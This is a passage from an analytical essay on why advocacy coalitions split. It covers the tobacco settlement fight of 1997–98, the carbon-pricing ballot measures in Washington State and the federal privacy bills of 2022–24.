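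By the following February the two sides looked closer. A draft letter from Koop and Kessler's committee to the leaders of Congress opposed immunity for "past, present, or future misdeeds". The names at the bottom included Myers, Julia Carol of Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, and the heads of the cancer, heart and lung charities. The draft doesn't prove that everyone signed, but it does suggest that the committee thought they might.

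Senator John McCain, a Republican, revised the June agreement to meet many of Koop and Kessler's demands, and in the spring of 1998 the Senate Commerce Committee approved his bill by 19 votes to 1. The bill would have raised the price of a pack of cigarettes by $1.10 over five years and the cost to the industry from $368.5 billion to $516 billion. It still capped the companies' liability but protected them less than the June agreement had.

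The camp's demands on price, at least, were now close together. The federal cigarette tax was 24 cents a pack. McCain's bill would have added $1.10 to the price, Myers and the American Heart Association wanted $1.50, and Kessler wanted $2. Koop and Kessler criticised the liability cap, while ENACT generally supported the bill and asked for improvements. White House staff tried that April to keep everyone aligned. In a memo before a meeting with Kessler, Bruce Reed, President Clinton's domestic policy adviser, wrote that "we need to be reasonable in our demands". He mainly feared a "skinny bill" that would raise cigarette prices and do little else.

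The companies had meanwhile turned against the bill. Steven Goldstone, the head of R.J. Reynolds, walked out of the negotiations and declared the bill dead, and the industry began an advertising campaign that the White House said cost $50 million. The companies tried to frame the bill as big taxes and big government. Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed it, partly because of the price increase. Once the industry had left, groups that had been willing to compromise saw less reason to offer concessions. In *Statement of M. Cass Wheeler* (1998), the American Heart Association questioned "why any industry immunity is even included".

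Amendments on the Senate floor removed the immunity provisions. Glantz, who had fought the June 1997 deal for a year, thought the bill now "didn't have anything bad in it". By his account, a majority of senators supported it, but the Republican leader, Trent Lott, and his allies killed it in June 1998 with procedural manoeuvres. Lott, who was Scruggs's brother-in-law, had authorised intermediaries to start work on a law in 1996, when the companies wanted one.

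### Did the split kill the bill?

Pertschuk thought the split did much of the damage. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of his book, he also blamed the industry's money and its friends in Congress, but thought the "killing blows" came from the tobacco control movement's own leaders.

The order of events partly supports him. The critics of immunity made the bill more expensive for the companies and weakened their protection, and the companies then withdrew their support. They would hardly have spent millions attacking a bill they still wanted, so the split and the industry's campaign are not really competing explanations. But ENACT, the moderate coalition, also wanted a larger price increase and tougher penalties than McCain proposed, and Clinton wanted the June deal's FDA terms changed. The companies would probably still have left if the whole camp had united behind ENACT's position.

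Advocates would have had to unite behind something close to the June 1997 text to keep the tobacco companies in the deal. This was never very likely, because even the groups that liked the deal wanted to rewrite it. The companies might have accepted stronger FDA authority in exchange for firm limits on lawsuits, which mattered most to them. Nobody found out, because those limits were already shrinking by the time the FDA terms improved.

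The split probably did more harm in the last weeks. Glantz and Pertschuk agree on this, which makes it fairly credible. Glantz said that distrust over immunity had kept health groups from "coming together strongly enough" as the bill improved. He approved of the amended text, so he partly passes the test of whether objectors return once the disputed term is gone. Working relationships did not recover as quickly. Still, a united movement would have had to overcome the industry's advertising and Lott's tactics, and then pass the bill through Gingrich's House. The companies' withdrawal and the Republican leaders' opposition probably account for most of the defeat, and the split for a smaller part.

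Myers's conduct contributed to the distrust. In *Smoke in their eyes*, a 2001 review in Tobacco Control, Shatenstein praised Pertschuk's book as a behind-the-scenes account but faulted him for passing over Myers's "secret, unilateral decision" to attend the first meeting. Former allies felt betrayed, and Tobacco-Free Kids was too new to have built much goodwill. Pertschuk conceded that Myers had not kept important advocates informed early on, which left Glantz to tell them what the talks meant.

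### What the advocates got by refusing

After the bill died, the industry and the attorneys general reached a smaller deal without Congress. In late 1998 the 46 states that had not already settled agreed to drop their claims in return for about $206 billion over the first 25 years (American Museum of Tort Law, *'98 Tobacco Settlement*). The companies gave up billboards and posters on public transport, but the deal included no FDA regulation and no penalty for missing targets on youth smoking. Smokers could still sue, alone or in class actions.

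Derthick's account of why so many states agreed to settle casts doubt on Glantz's plan to win a little more in each state. Judges had dismissed Indiana's and Idaho's cases and part of Washington's, and several states had never sued. Only a minority of the remaining attorneys general had strong cases and little pressure to settle. The rising offers that had encouraged the critics in 1997 might not have continued for long.

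The states have also spent little of the money on tobacco control. In fiscal year 2024 they received nearly $26 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes and planned to spend 2.8% of it, or $728.6 million, on preventing smoking and helping people quit, according to ACS CAN (2024), the American Cancer Society's advocacy arm. In 1997 the attorneys general had recommended that Congress set aside money for health programmes, rising to about $3 billion a year before inflation. This comparison somewhat overstates the 1997 deal's advantage, because it leaves out today's federal spending and Congress might have diverted the money too.

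The critics' best evidence is what happened to policy and smoking afterwards. In *The "Global Settlement" with the Tobacco Industry*, Givel and Glantz (2004) compared the 1997 terms with later laws, settlements and court judgments. They found that advocates had since won many of the same policies and several that went further, with FDA regulation the main exception. Glantz was himself one of the critics, but other figures also support their case. An advocate told the Chicago Sun-Times that about 1,650 communities restricted smoking in public by 2003, over 20% more than in 1998 (*Tobacco Settlement Has Failed to Clear the Air*, 2003). High school smoking fell by 57% between 1997 and 2013, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The June 1997 deal aimed for a 60% fall in ten years, measured from a different baseline, and nobody knows whether its penalties would have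 achieved that.

FDA regulation was a large exception. Glantz had expected the agency to win in the Supreme Court, but it lost 5–4 in 2000. Only Congress could then give the agency authority over tobacco, and it did not do so until 2009.

### The 2009 Act

By then Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, had switched to supporting FDA regulation. Mike Szymanczyk took over the company in late 1997 and gave it a new aim of being "responsible, effective, and respected", as *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes* describes. Philip Morris and Tobacco-Free Kids both backed the bill that became the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it and complained that advertising limits would lock in Marlboro's lead.

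Some advocates also objected. Michael Siegel, a public health professor at Boston University, argued that FDA oversight would lead people to think the government had made cigarettes safe. Others pointed out that the Act banned fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes but not menthol, which most Black smokers used.

Unlike the 1997 deal, the Act did not restrict smokers' lawsuits. States could still pass stricter rules on sales, smoking in public places and taxes, and they gained some power over where and when companies advertised cigarettes. The Act barred stricter state rules mainly on product standards and labels. The FDA could require cuts in nicotine without the formal proceedings that the 1997 negotiators had accepted, but it could never require a cut to zero, which the 1997 deal would have allowed after twelve years.

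The Act supports part of each side's case. Advocates got federal regulation without granting the companies immunity, as Glantz's side had said they should. But they got it twelve years after the June deal, and only after the biggest company stopped fighting it, as Pertschuk would have expected.

### E-cigarettes

The 2009 Act also shaped the next dispute. To sell a new tobacco product, a company must persuade the FDA that sales would protect public health overall, counting both the smokers who might switch and the young people who might start. E-cigarettes heat a nicotine liquid without burning tobacco, so they expose users to far fewer toxic chemicals than cigarettes do, but they also appeal to teenagers.

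In July 2025 the FDA authorised Juul, the brand at the centre of the rise in teenage vaping. Myers's old organisation, now named the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, called the decision a big step backward. ACS CAN sees claims that new products are less harmful as an old industry tactic, with some reason, since companies once marketed "light" cigarettes that way. Some tobacco researchers think this caution leads to more deaths. In 2021 fifteen past presidents of the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco argued that American health groups concentrated on the risk to young people and gave too little weight to adult smokers who might quit.

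This is a frame dispute over whether the main problem is nicotine addiction or death from smoke. It differs from the 1997 fight because the FDA decides on one product at a time, and the groups can disagree without having to accept or reject a joint proposal. They can also still work together. In April 2026 the American Lung Association and Tobacco-Free Kids, which took opposite sides in 1997, joined ACS CAN, the Truth Initiative (created with money from the 1998 settlement) and two other groups in asking the government to restore staff at the CDC.

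## Why did environmental groups in Washington State refuse to back a carbon tax?

Washington State has considered three laws to put a price on carbon emissions. Voters rejected a tax in 2016 and a fee in 2018, and the legislature passed a system of tradable permits in 2021. Mostly the same groups took part each time, but different groups objected as the terms changed. This makes the three cases something like an experiment on why allies split, although the opposition's budget and the type of election also changed.

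A carbon price charges fuel sellers, power plants and factories for each ton of carbon dioxide, which makes fossil fuels more expensive and gives people a reason to use less of them. By 2016 most environmental groups wanted such a price, according to the political scientist Barry Rabe (cited in Storrow, 2016, *Why are greens opposing a carbon tax?*). In Washington they fought over how to use the revenue.

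### Two campaigns and one ballot

The 2016 measure, Initiative 732 (I-732), came from Carbon Washington, a small grassroots organisation co-founded by the economist Yoram Bauman. The tax would have started at $15 a ton, risen to $25 after six months, and then climbed by 3.5% a year towards $100 (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019, *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*). To make the measure revenue-neutral, the state would have cut its sales tax from 6.5% to 5.5%, nearly abolished a business tax on manufacturers, and paid rebates to more than 400,000 low-income households. Bauman thought Republicans would never support a climate law full of new spending but might support one that cut other taxes.

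The state's larger environmental groups had joined unions and organisations of immigrants and people of colour in the Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy. The Alliance wanted to charge polluters and spend the money on clean energy and on the communities that pollution harms most. Grist reported that it began work on a proposal in 2014 and consulted community organisations widely.

Carbon Washington moved faster than the Alliance. In the spring of 2015 the Alliance was backing Governor Jay Inslee's climate bill. The bill was headed for defeat, but the Alliance's leaders were worried by weak polls and did not file their own initiative, according to Daily Kos' *WA state climate initiative conflict on road to resolution* (2015). Its writer had gathered signatures for I-732. In October 2015 the Alliance announced that it would run a measure the next year. That same month Bauman delivered nearly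 250,000 signatures to the state, and his volunteers were still collecting.

The disagreement could be narrow. Conservation Northwest had "nothing inherently against" revenue neutrality, its director wrote (Friedman (2015), in *Support the Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy's carbon initiative*). But it preferred the Alliance's plan because it thought I-732's price was too low to change behaviour, and because polls showed that Republican voters opposed I-732 anyway.

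In December the two sides tried to merge. I-732 had done even worse in a poll that Carbon Washington ran with The Nature Conservancy, a large environmental charity, than in polls by its critics. Spending the revenue on clean energy, clean water and forests was more popular, even among conservatives and moderates. The Alliance's core environmental groups offered to run a fee of that kind in 2016 if Carbon Washington held back its signatures. They also offered it an equal say in the campaign and a deposit that would cover a new signature drive if they broke their word. On 21 December Bauman wrote that his group was "leaning towards embracing the alternative measure", according to Northwest News Network's *Carbon Tax Initiative Sponsors Consider Not Turning In Signatures* (2015).

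Two days later, Carbon Washington's executive committee debated the offer for almost three hours and turned it down. Many volunteers had objected, and some called it a betrayal. One supporter quoted in Seattle Weekly (2015) asked why the other groups had not brought their plan two months earlier, when there was time to examine it and build trust. Carbon Washington had spent months on legal review and financial projections for I-732 but had less than two weeks to evaluate its replacement.

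By then the two sides were close on policy, since both were discussing a simple charge per ton at a set rate. The deposit dealt with the risk that the partners would withdraw, but nothing could make up for the lack of time. The leaders who wanted the merger also had to persuade people who had campaigned on street corners for I-732. Carbon Washington was like the participatory organisations that Gamson found so prone to splitting in this way, although the merger failed without the group itself breaking up.

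Davis Wright Tremaine's *Climate change regulation starts to take shape in Washington State* (2016) reports that the legislature could still have placed an alternative beside I-732 on the ballot but did nothing. The Alliance then dropped its own 2016 measure. Gregg Small, a chair of the Alliance and head of the environmental group Climate Solutions, said that two competing measures would probably both have lost. The Alliance's members therefore had to take a position on an initiative that others had written.

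### Revenue, equity and consultation

The state's budget office projected that I-732 would reduce the general fund by $797 million over six fiscal years. Supporters answered that officials had counted the low-income rebate twice. According to Anderson and colleagues, the official estimate was a loss of 0.95% of state revenue, while the Sightline Institute, a Seattle think tank, estimated a loss of 0.27% and Carbon Washington a gain of 1.1% to 1.6%. These differences are small for such a forecast, but the unions and social justice groups were already pressing for more money for schools and social services, and they saw even a small loss as a move in the wrong direction.

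The Alliance wanted the revenue for other purposes, so more accurate calculations would not have settled the dispute. Becky Kelley, president of the Washington Environmental Council, told Storrow that legislators rarely amend citizens' initiatives, so an initiative tends to be as far as a reform goes. Opponents feared that passing a revenue-neutral tax would make it harder to pass a revenue-raising one later. Bauman, by contrast, expected the legislature to make small improvements.

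Nothing in I-732 prevented a later law. In the accept-or-refuse model, though, its critics put *f*, the chance that accepting rules out something better, well above zero, while Bauman put it near zero. The critics put it higher because the state would already have committed the carbon money to tax cuts, and a second carbon measure would have needed another exhausting campaign.

The dispute over equity was about the best way to help poor people. Jill Mangaliman, who led the Seattle group Got Green, said in The Seattle Globalist's *Environmental groups split over racial, economic equity in I-732* that polluters would pass the tax on to low-income communities. Many poor families had moved to suburbs with few buses and had to drive. Jason Puracal, a former Carbon Washington employee, called the sales tax cut and rebate the state's biggest anti-poverty measure since 1977. Bauman said, more neutrally,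 that the Alliance wanted a fund that communities would control, while his side wanted to give money to households.

Mangaliman's point about prices also applied to the Alliance's plan, since any carbon price raises the cost of petrol. I-732 would have compensated many poor households more directly. But these groups also cared about health and local jobs, and a rebate does not reduce pollution from a nearby refinery.

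The third complaint was that Carbon Washington had written its measure without involving the communities it would affect. The state chapter of the Sierra Club (2016), a national environmental group, argued that people of colour and people on low incomes should be "at the front and center" of such discussions. After the Sightline Institute published a favourable analysis of the measure, several environmental justice organisations wrote an open letter accusing it of speaking for their communities without consulting them.

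This fits the idea that groups reject deals they had no part in. Moderate and radical groups objected together, and many of their complaints were about how Bauman's group, Carbon Washington, had drafted the measure. But it is hard to tell whether they objected to being left out or to how the measure used the revenue, because the groups that felt left out were also the ones that would have asked for the money. Carbon Washington had also refused an offer that would have brought them in.

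For some objectors, the disagreement seems to have been large. When the radio station KUOW asked Ellicott Dandy of OneAmerica, an immigrant rights group in the Alliance, whether she would regret her position if no other carbon tax ever passed, she said "No." In the model, she valued I-732 no more than existing law, so no forecast about later bills could have changed her mind. Small, by contrast, wanted a carbon price, stressed that Climate Solutions did not oppose I-732, and in October was still undecided about his own vote.

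### Who opposed it and who only declined

Washington Conservation Voters and the Washington State Labor Council recommended a "no" vote on I-732, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *One state tests liberals' ability to rally around a carbon tax*. The state Democratic Party, Governor Inslee and Front and Centered, a coalition of groups led by people of colour, also opposed it. Audubon Washington, the state branch of the bird conservation society, campaigned for it while still belonging to the Alliance. Other supporters included 27 environmental and energy groups, three Republican state senators and the actor Leonardo DiCaprio. These groups split in the strict sense, because they took opposite public positions on one proposal.

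The Sierra Club and Climate Solutions took a "do not support" position on the carbon tax. The Sierra Club's rules distinguish this from both "neutral" and "oppose". The Alliance itself took no formal position, according to The Christian Science Monitor, which had to correct its article for blurring the two kinds of refusal. Other accounts list the Alliance among the opponents. Grist described the Sightline Institute as neutral, while Anderson and colleagues list it as a supporter.

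Opponents had an interest in ignoring the difference between declining to support I-732 and opposing it. An opinion article by critics of the measure on Common Dreams (2016) listed the Sierra Club and Climate Solutions alongside the Labor Council and the Democratic Party, under the heading that most people who cared about climate and communities did not support it. A voter who saw the list would probably not have noticed that some of the groups weren't asking for a "no" vote.

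The Sierra Club was also divided internally. Its state committee voted 11 to 1 in April 2016 to adopt a "do not support" position on I-732. In August, some members and committee members tried to change the position to "neither support nor oppose". Seattle Weekly's *Sierra Club Members Dispute Sierra Club Position on Carbon Tax Measure* (2016) reported that national staff invoked a bylaw to stop them. A volunteer on the national bylaws committee said a reversal would damage the club's credibility with the public and with partner organisations. Some long-standing members resigned.

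The club's decision therefore depended on its partners as well as on the measure's text. The chapter had spent years building relationships with unions and communities of colour, and it promised to keep working with them whatever happened in November. Endorsing a measure that partners dislike strains such relationships, and the model in the second section leaves this strain out. It may explain why "do not support" appealed to several groups, since that position let them stay loyal to the Alliance without campaigning against a carbon tax.

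### Did the split sink I-732?

I-732 won 40.75% of the vote in November 2016, although its supporters had outspent the formal opposition by more than two to one. Only King County, which includes Seattle, gave it a majority, according to the Carbon Tax Center's *The 2016 Washington state carbon tax referendum* (2016).

The argument that the split helped defeat I-732 relies partly on polls. A late October poll had the measure ahead 40% to 32%, with 28% undecided. If that was right, almost all the undecided voters went on to vote "no", as might happen if left-leaning voters heard doubts from groups they trusted. But Audubon Washington's own figures put support at only 34% at about that time. In *Lessons Learned from the I-732 Campaign* (Gatton, 2016), Audubon's director listed other environmentalists' response among six factors that may have hurt the campaign. The others included a late start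 to voter education, low turnout, and a ballot question that used the word "tax" five times.

The Alliance proposed its own measure, Initiative 1631, two years later, after another carbon tax bill from Inslee fell one or two votes short in the legislature. The initiative would have charged a fee of $15 a ton from 2020, rising by $2 a year until the state met its climate targets. It reserved 70% of the money for clean air and energy, 25% for water and forests, and 5% for communities. Vox (2018) described the campaign as doing nearly everything the opposite way from I-732. Jeff Johnson, president of the Labor Council, called the coalition the broadest he had joined in 32 years in the state, according to Planetizen's *Ballot Initiative Launched After Gov. Jay Inslee Withdraws Carbon Tax Bill*.

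The Sierra Club, Climate Solutions and Front and Centered all endorsed I-1631, as did Audubon and Carbon Washington. The objectors returned once the disputed terms were gone, which suggests that those terms were their real reason. Carbon Washington's endorsement is perhaps more striking, since its committee had rejected much the same kind of fee in December 2015. It also accepted a lower price, since by 2025 I-1631's fee would have been $25 a ton and I-732's tax about $32, before inflation.

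I-1631 also lost, with 43.44% of the vote. The table compares the two votes and the 2024 vote on repealing the state's later climate law. The spending figures come from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections.

| Ballot measure | Share voting for the climate policy | Spent for the policy | Spent against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-732, carbon tax with tax cuts (2016) | 40.75% | $3.2 million | $1.4 million |
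| I-1631, carbon fee with green spending (2018) | 43.44% | $16.4 million | $31.6 million |
| I-2117, repeal of the 2021 law (2024) | 61.95% (voting "no" to repeal) | $22.7 million* | $15.2 million* |

*Includes some spending on other measures on the same ballot.

I-1631 had a more united camp behind it than I-732 but did less than three points better. Anderson and colleagues compared the two results across 6,038 voting precincts and found that I-1631 did 3.3 points better than I-732 in liberal precincts and 0.7 points worse in conservative ones. Each side had predicted roughly this trade-off, but it was much smaller than either had hoped. Precincts' votes on other ballot measures, such as gun control and the minimum wage, explained about 90% of the variation in support for the carbon measures. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the tax would cost $266 per person per year in the average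 precinct, and found that voters gave little weight to the tax cuts or green spending meant to make up for it. UW SMEA's *Why did I-1631 fail?* (2018) summarises a blunter explanation from three University of Washington researchers, who said that people in the state do not like new taxes, particularly when they think the benefits will go to other communities.

The comparison is seriously flawed because the opposition spent 22 times as much in 2018 as in 2016. BP alone gave $13.15 million despite saying it supported a carbon tax, as the Union of Concerned Scientists complained in *Oil Companies Spent Record Amounts to Successfully Block WA Carbon Fee* (2018). Unity among environmental groups could have added several points of support that the oil companies' advertising then reversed. Anderson and colleagues surveyed people across the country on the eve of the 2018 vote. Support for the fee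 was 20 points lower in Washington than among similar people elsewhere, with no such gap on other environmental policies. They attribute the difference to the campaigning in Washington, but their method cannot separate the effect of the oil companies' advertisements from the effect of voters remembering environmentalists' criticism of a carbon tax two years before.

The oil industry's modest spending in 2016 also has two possible explanations. American Fuel and Petrochemical Manufacturers, a trade association of refiners, was a top contributor to the campaign against I-732, according to Eos, but the whole campaign spent only $1.4 million. The oil companies may have thought a divided movement would lose even if they spent little, or they may have disliked a revenue-neutral tax less than a fee that funded their competitors. Anderson and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. If the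 first is right, the industry would also have spent more against a united I-732 campaign.

I-732 fell about nine points short of passing. Even if I-1631's entire gain in liberal precincts came from unity, and none from its more popular spending, the same gain would have closed about a third of that gap. The split probably lost I-732 some votes, but it is unlikely to have caused its defeat.

### The law that passed

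In January 2021 Senator Reuven Carlyle introduced the Climate Commitment Act at Inslee's request. It used cap-and-trade, in which the state limits total emissions and large emitters must hold a permit, called an allowance, for every ton they emit. Companies buy allowances at state auctions or from one another, and the state lowers the limit over time, aiming to cut emissions to 95% below 1990 levels by 2050. Some energy-intensive manufacturers get free allowances until 2034. The auction money goes to clean energy, transport and other programmes, and a new Environmental Justice Council recommends how to invest some of it, according to Washington House Democrats.

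The bill raised money, as the critics of I-732 had wanted, and gave their constituents an official voice in spending it, but several of these critics still opposed it. Puget Sound Sage, a Seattle group that had fought I-732, rejected "all forms of cap-and-trade" in *Pollution Profiteering Masking as Climate Policy* (Banerjee and Peterson, 2021). Front and Centered's *Senate Considering False Promise of Cap and Trade* objected that the system would let toxic pollution continue. In a joint letter that April, Climate Justice Advocates Concerned by SB 5126 (2021) told legislators that it was "not OK to just go along" without listening to environmental justice communities. The signatories included the Na'ah Illahee Fund, an Indigenous organisation.

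Their evidence came mostly from California, which had run cap-and-trade since 2013. An opinion article in The Urbanist cited an estimate that the system accounted for as little as 5% of the state's emission cuts, and a ProPublica finding that 52 facilities had increased their average emissions in the system's first three years. Neither figure shows what those facilities would have emitted without the system, but they support the narrower complaint that pollution can rise in a particular neighbourhood while the state's total falls.

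Front and Centered had endorsed I-1631, though the same complaint applied to it, since a refinery could have paid that fee and kept polluting. Free allowances and trading made the 2021 bill worse from its point of view, but the groups had also helped write I-1631 in 2018, whereas the governor and legislators wrote the 2021 bill. Consultation probably mattered in its own right, and this is clearer in 2021 than in 2016 because there was much less dispute over the money.

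Other groups accepted the bill. In *Climate Commitment Act Advances in Washington State House* (2021), the Environmental Defense Fund called its limits binding and praised its measures against local pollution. The Nature Conservancy registered as "pro" to stay in the negotiations, while warning that the bill might not cut emissions much or protect the most polluted communities. Rebecca Saldaña had led Puget Sound Sage when it opposed I-732, and Peninsula Daily News quoted her then saying that the burden "would be on those who can least afford it". Puget Sound Sage also opposed the 2021 bill, but by then Saldaña was a state senator, and the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report E2SSB 5126* (2021) lists her among its original sponsors. She also sponsored the companion law on environmental justice in state agencies.

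The bill passed with Democratic votes against Republican opposition. The 2021 split was at least as principled as the one in 2016, but it did less damage because the sponsors needed a majority of legislators rather than voters. The objecting groups could not take that majority away, and Democrats had little reason to think another climate bill would be easier to pass.

In November 2024, 61.95% of voters rejected Initiative 2117, which would have repealed the Act and banned any similar system, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington Initiative 2117*. Brian Heywood, a hedge fund manager, financed the initiative. The campaign against repeal included Audubon, The Nature Conservancy, unions, Microsoft and BP, which had been the largest donor against I-1631 six years earlier. The Sierra Club also urged a "no" vote.

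This vote differed from the earlier two because voters were defending a law that already funded programmes. The ballot question stated that repeal would reduce funding for transport, clean air and renewable energy. In a May poll that left out this sentence, 41% favoured repeal and 31% opposed it. When the pollster included it in September, 30% favoured repeal and 46% opposed it. The campaign may account for part of the change, but the wording surely contributed. The Alliance had argued since 2015 that voters respond to concrete spending, and in this vote they did, though only once the spending had begun.

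### The federal bill of 2009–10

The Alliance's approach was partly a reaction to the defeat of the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have created a national cap-and-trade system. The House of Representatives passed the bill in 2009, but it failed in the Senate the next year. Small told Grist the lesson was that "the climate community can't do it on their own".

Waxman-Markey owed much of its design to the United States Climate Action Partnership, a coalition in which large companies, including General Electric and Duke Energy, worked out a joint proposal with the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and other environmental groups. Much like Pertschuk on tobacco, the coalition reasoned that Congress would pass a strong law only if part of the industry wanted it. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth opposed the bill from the left. They thought it gave polluters too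 many free permits and too many ways around the cap, and they objected that it would take away some of the Environmental Protection Agency's existing power to regulate greenhouse gases. That last provision was a lock-in clause in the ordinary sense, because the government would have lost an older tool even if the new system turned out weak.

The use of carbon revenue was also contentious. Cesia Kearns of the Sierra Club told The Christian Science Monitor that it had been "a key issue" in Congress, as it later was in Washington State.

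The Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol gave the best-known explanation of the defeat in *Naming the Problem* (2013), and it does not depend on the split. She argued that USCAP had prepared for a bargain among insiders while Republican voters and activists were turning against climate policy. USCAP's members had no organised base around the country to press wavering legislators, while supporters of health care reform had built one, and their law passed in the same Congress. Joseph Romm, a prominent climate blogger, replied that Skocpol had been too easy on President Obama, who put his effort into health care and never pushed the Senate hard on climate. The two explanations are compatible, since a president has more reason to push when voters are organised behind a bill.

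Skocpol recommended building a broad movement and returning the carbon revenue to citizens as a dividend, so that ordinary people would have a stake in the law. In Washington State, the Alliance built a broad movement, while its rival Carbon Washington wanted to return the revenue. Both lost at the polls, but no campaign tried the two approaches together. The law that lasted paid no dividend, but it gave unions, tribes and transport agencies money they would lose if it were repealed, and many of them fought to keep it in 2024.

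## Why do privacy groups keep dividing over federal law?

American privacy groups largely agree on what companies should be allowed to do with personal data, but they keep dividing over how much state law to give up for a federal law. Congress usually treats this as a trade between preemption, which Republicans and business groups want, and a private right of action, which Democrats and most advocates want.

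Bills before the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 differed on whether to override state privacy laws and allow private lawsuits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022). A Republican draft of November 2021 would have overridden state laws and allowed no private lawsuits. A bill from Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, would have allowed lawsuits and overridden only those state laws that protected people less. The ADPPA would have overridden state laws and allowed lawsuits, with exceptions to each.

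### What the 2022 bill would have done

The ADPPA would have let companies collect, use or share personal data only as far as reasonably necessary for a service the person had asked for, or for one of seventeen listed purposes. Companies would have needed consent to pass on sensitive data, such as health records or precise location. They could not have targeted advertising at people they knew to be under 17, or used data in ways that discriminated by race, sex and similar characteristics. The largest companies would have had to assess their algorithms for possible harm.

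The limit on collection was the biggest change. Most American privacy rules let companies collect any data they like if they disclose it in a privacy policy, and leave it to consumers to object.

The bill would have overridden state laws "covered by" its provisions, including the general privacy laws of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia, the only states that had such laws at the time. It exempted sixteen categories of state law, such as general consumer protection and data breach notification, and a few laws by name, including Illinois's biometric and genetic privacy acts and California's right to sue over data breaches.

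These exceptions annoyed people on both sides. ITIF's *Review of the Proposed “American Data Privacy and Protection Act,” Part 1*, a think tank's critique of an early draft, argued that the list was so long it defeated the purpose of one national rule, and that favouring Illinois and California "reeks of backroom dealing". Californians for Consumer Privacy thought the bill favoured only Illinois, and pointed out that a congresswoman from Illinois chaired the subcommittee responsible for it.

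The bill would have let people sue starting two years after it passed. They would first have had to notify federal or state officials and, in some cases, give the company a chance to fix the problem. They could not have sued over violations of the bill's limit on data collection. The ACLU also objected that the bill set no fixed damages, because the harm from a privacy violation is hard to put a dollar value on. The version the ACLU read had a four-year delay, which it feared would give a later Congress time to gut the right to sue before anyone used it. Two days later, the committee halved the delay.

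The bill would still have let companies force most adults into private arbitration. EFF had particular reason to object, because AT&T had used an arbitration clause to escape EFF's lawsuit over the sale of customers' locations. ITIF thought even this limited right to sue would produce "expensive, frivolous lawsuits".

### National protection against state freedom

The supporters' best argument was that 45 states had no general privacy law. EPIC and the other 47 signatories of the August letter also argued that Californians would gain. Three of those signatories, EPIC, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, had compared the bill with California's law on 25 points. They judged the bill stronger on 14, the two roughly equal on nine and California's law stronger on two. Those figures come from Brookings' *Will California be the death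 of national privacy legislation?*, a 2022 commentary by the privacy scholar Cameron Kerry, who supported the bill. The three groups also supported it, so their tally is weak evidence. But Kerry also named independent experts who thought the bill stronger, and he found few people outside California who disagreed.

Opponents of preemption worried mainly that the federal rules would become outdated and that states would be unable to pass stronger ones. Californians for Consumer Privacy compared the ADPPA to the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which Congress wrote for the technology of the day. Its rule letting police obtain emails stored for more than 180 days without a warrant was still in place 36 years later. The ACLU noted that legislators in Massachusetts, New York and Washington had already introduced bills with stronger duties than the ADPPA's. Preemption would have stopped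 those states from passing them.

Both arguments could be right, since a law can be better than California's when it passes and worse ten years later. Kerry conceded that California's law might adapt better because an agency writes much of the detail through regulations. He suggested giving the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) more power to write rules on specified subjects, which would have answered part of the objection without reopening the dispute over preemption. The privacy scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove thought the ADPPA was stronger than California's law but would still have preferred to leave room for the states. Solove, in *5 Essential ADPPA Reads*, said he would "happily support" the bill if California got a waiver like the one it has under the Clean Air Act, which lets the state set stricter limits on car exhaust.

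In the accept-or-refuse model, either change would have lowered *f*, the chance that accepting a bill rules out something better. The drafters adopted neither. They had less room to change the bill than the privacy groups' arguments might suggest, because the clause the groups disliked also brought in Republican votes.

This was clearest when the House committee met in July 2022. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to make the bill a floor that states could exceed, and the committee voted it down. Scott Peters, also a California Democrat, said that without preemption the bill would not be bipartisan, as Eggerton reported in *California Democrats Differ Over Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation*. Both represented people who stood to lose the same state law, but Eshoo could not call the bill an improvement for her constituents, while Peters thought it protected his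 at least as well on data collection, discrimination and children. A strong state law gives legislators more to lose from preemption, but it doesn't determine how they weigh the rest of the bill.

### Pelosi's refusal

The committee's 53–2 vote brought California's government into the dispute. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2022), which enforces the state's law, voted unanimously on 28 July to oppose the bill and any other that sought to override that law. The agency had its own powers to protect, since the ADPPA would have let it enforce the federal law but taken away much of its power to write rules. Governor Gavin Newsom and other state leaders also lobbied Pelosi, a fellow Californian.

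Pelosi announced on 1 September that she could not support the bill as it stood. Newsom and others had told her that it did not guarantee the same essential protections as California's law, according to Axios' *Pelosi rejects bipartisan privacy bill* (2022). She added that "states must be allowed to address rapid changes in technology". Frank Pallone, the Democrat who chaired the House committee, promised to keep talking. On 9 December, 23 organisations made a last appeal for a vote, which Pelosi never held. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Request to Advance H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), they called that Congress the best opportunity for the next few years.

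It is hard to say how much the split among advocates contributed to Pelosi's refusal. She credited Newsom, and California's officials would have opposed the bill whatever EFF did. But the objections from EFF and the ACLU made it easier for her to present the refusal as a defence of privacy. That would have been harder if every major privacy group had told her the bill would leave Californians better off, though she might well have refused anyway.

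Kerry expected the bill to pass the House easily if Pelosi allowed a vote. Its passage in the Senate was less certain, because Cantwell had criticised "major enforcement holes" in the bill and had not signed on. A large House majority might have put pressure on her, or she might have blocked the bill for the same reasons EFF disliked it. Her refusal to support it was at least as serious an obstacle as the split among privacy groups.

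### The 2024 bill

Cantwell co-wrote the next attempt, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who by then chaired the House committee. Their draft, released in April 2024, kept most of the ADPPA's structure. It let people sue as soon as the law took effect, but it exempted small businesses altogether and no longer spared Illinois's biometric law. People could still claim the Illinois law's remedies in some cases.

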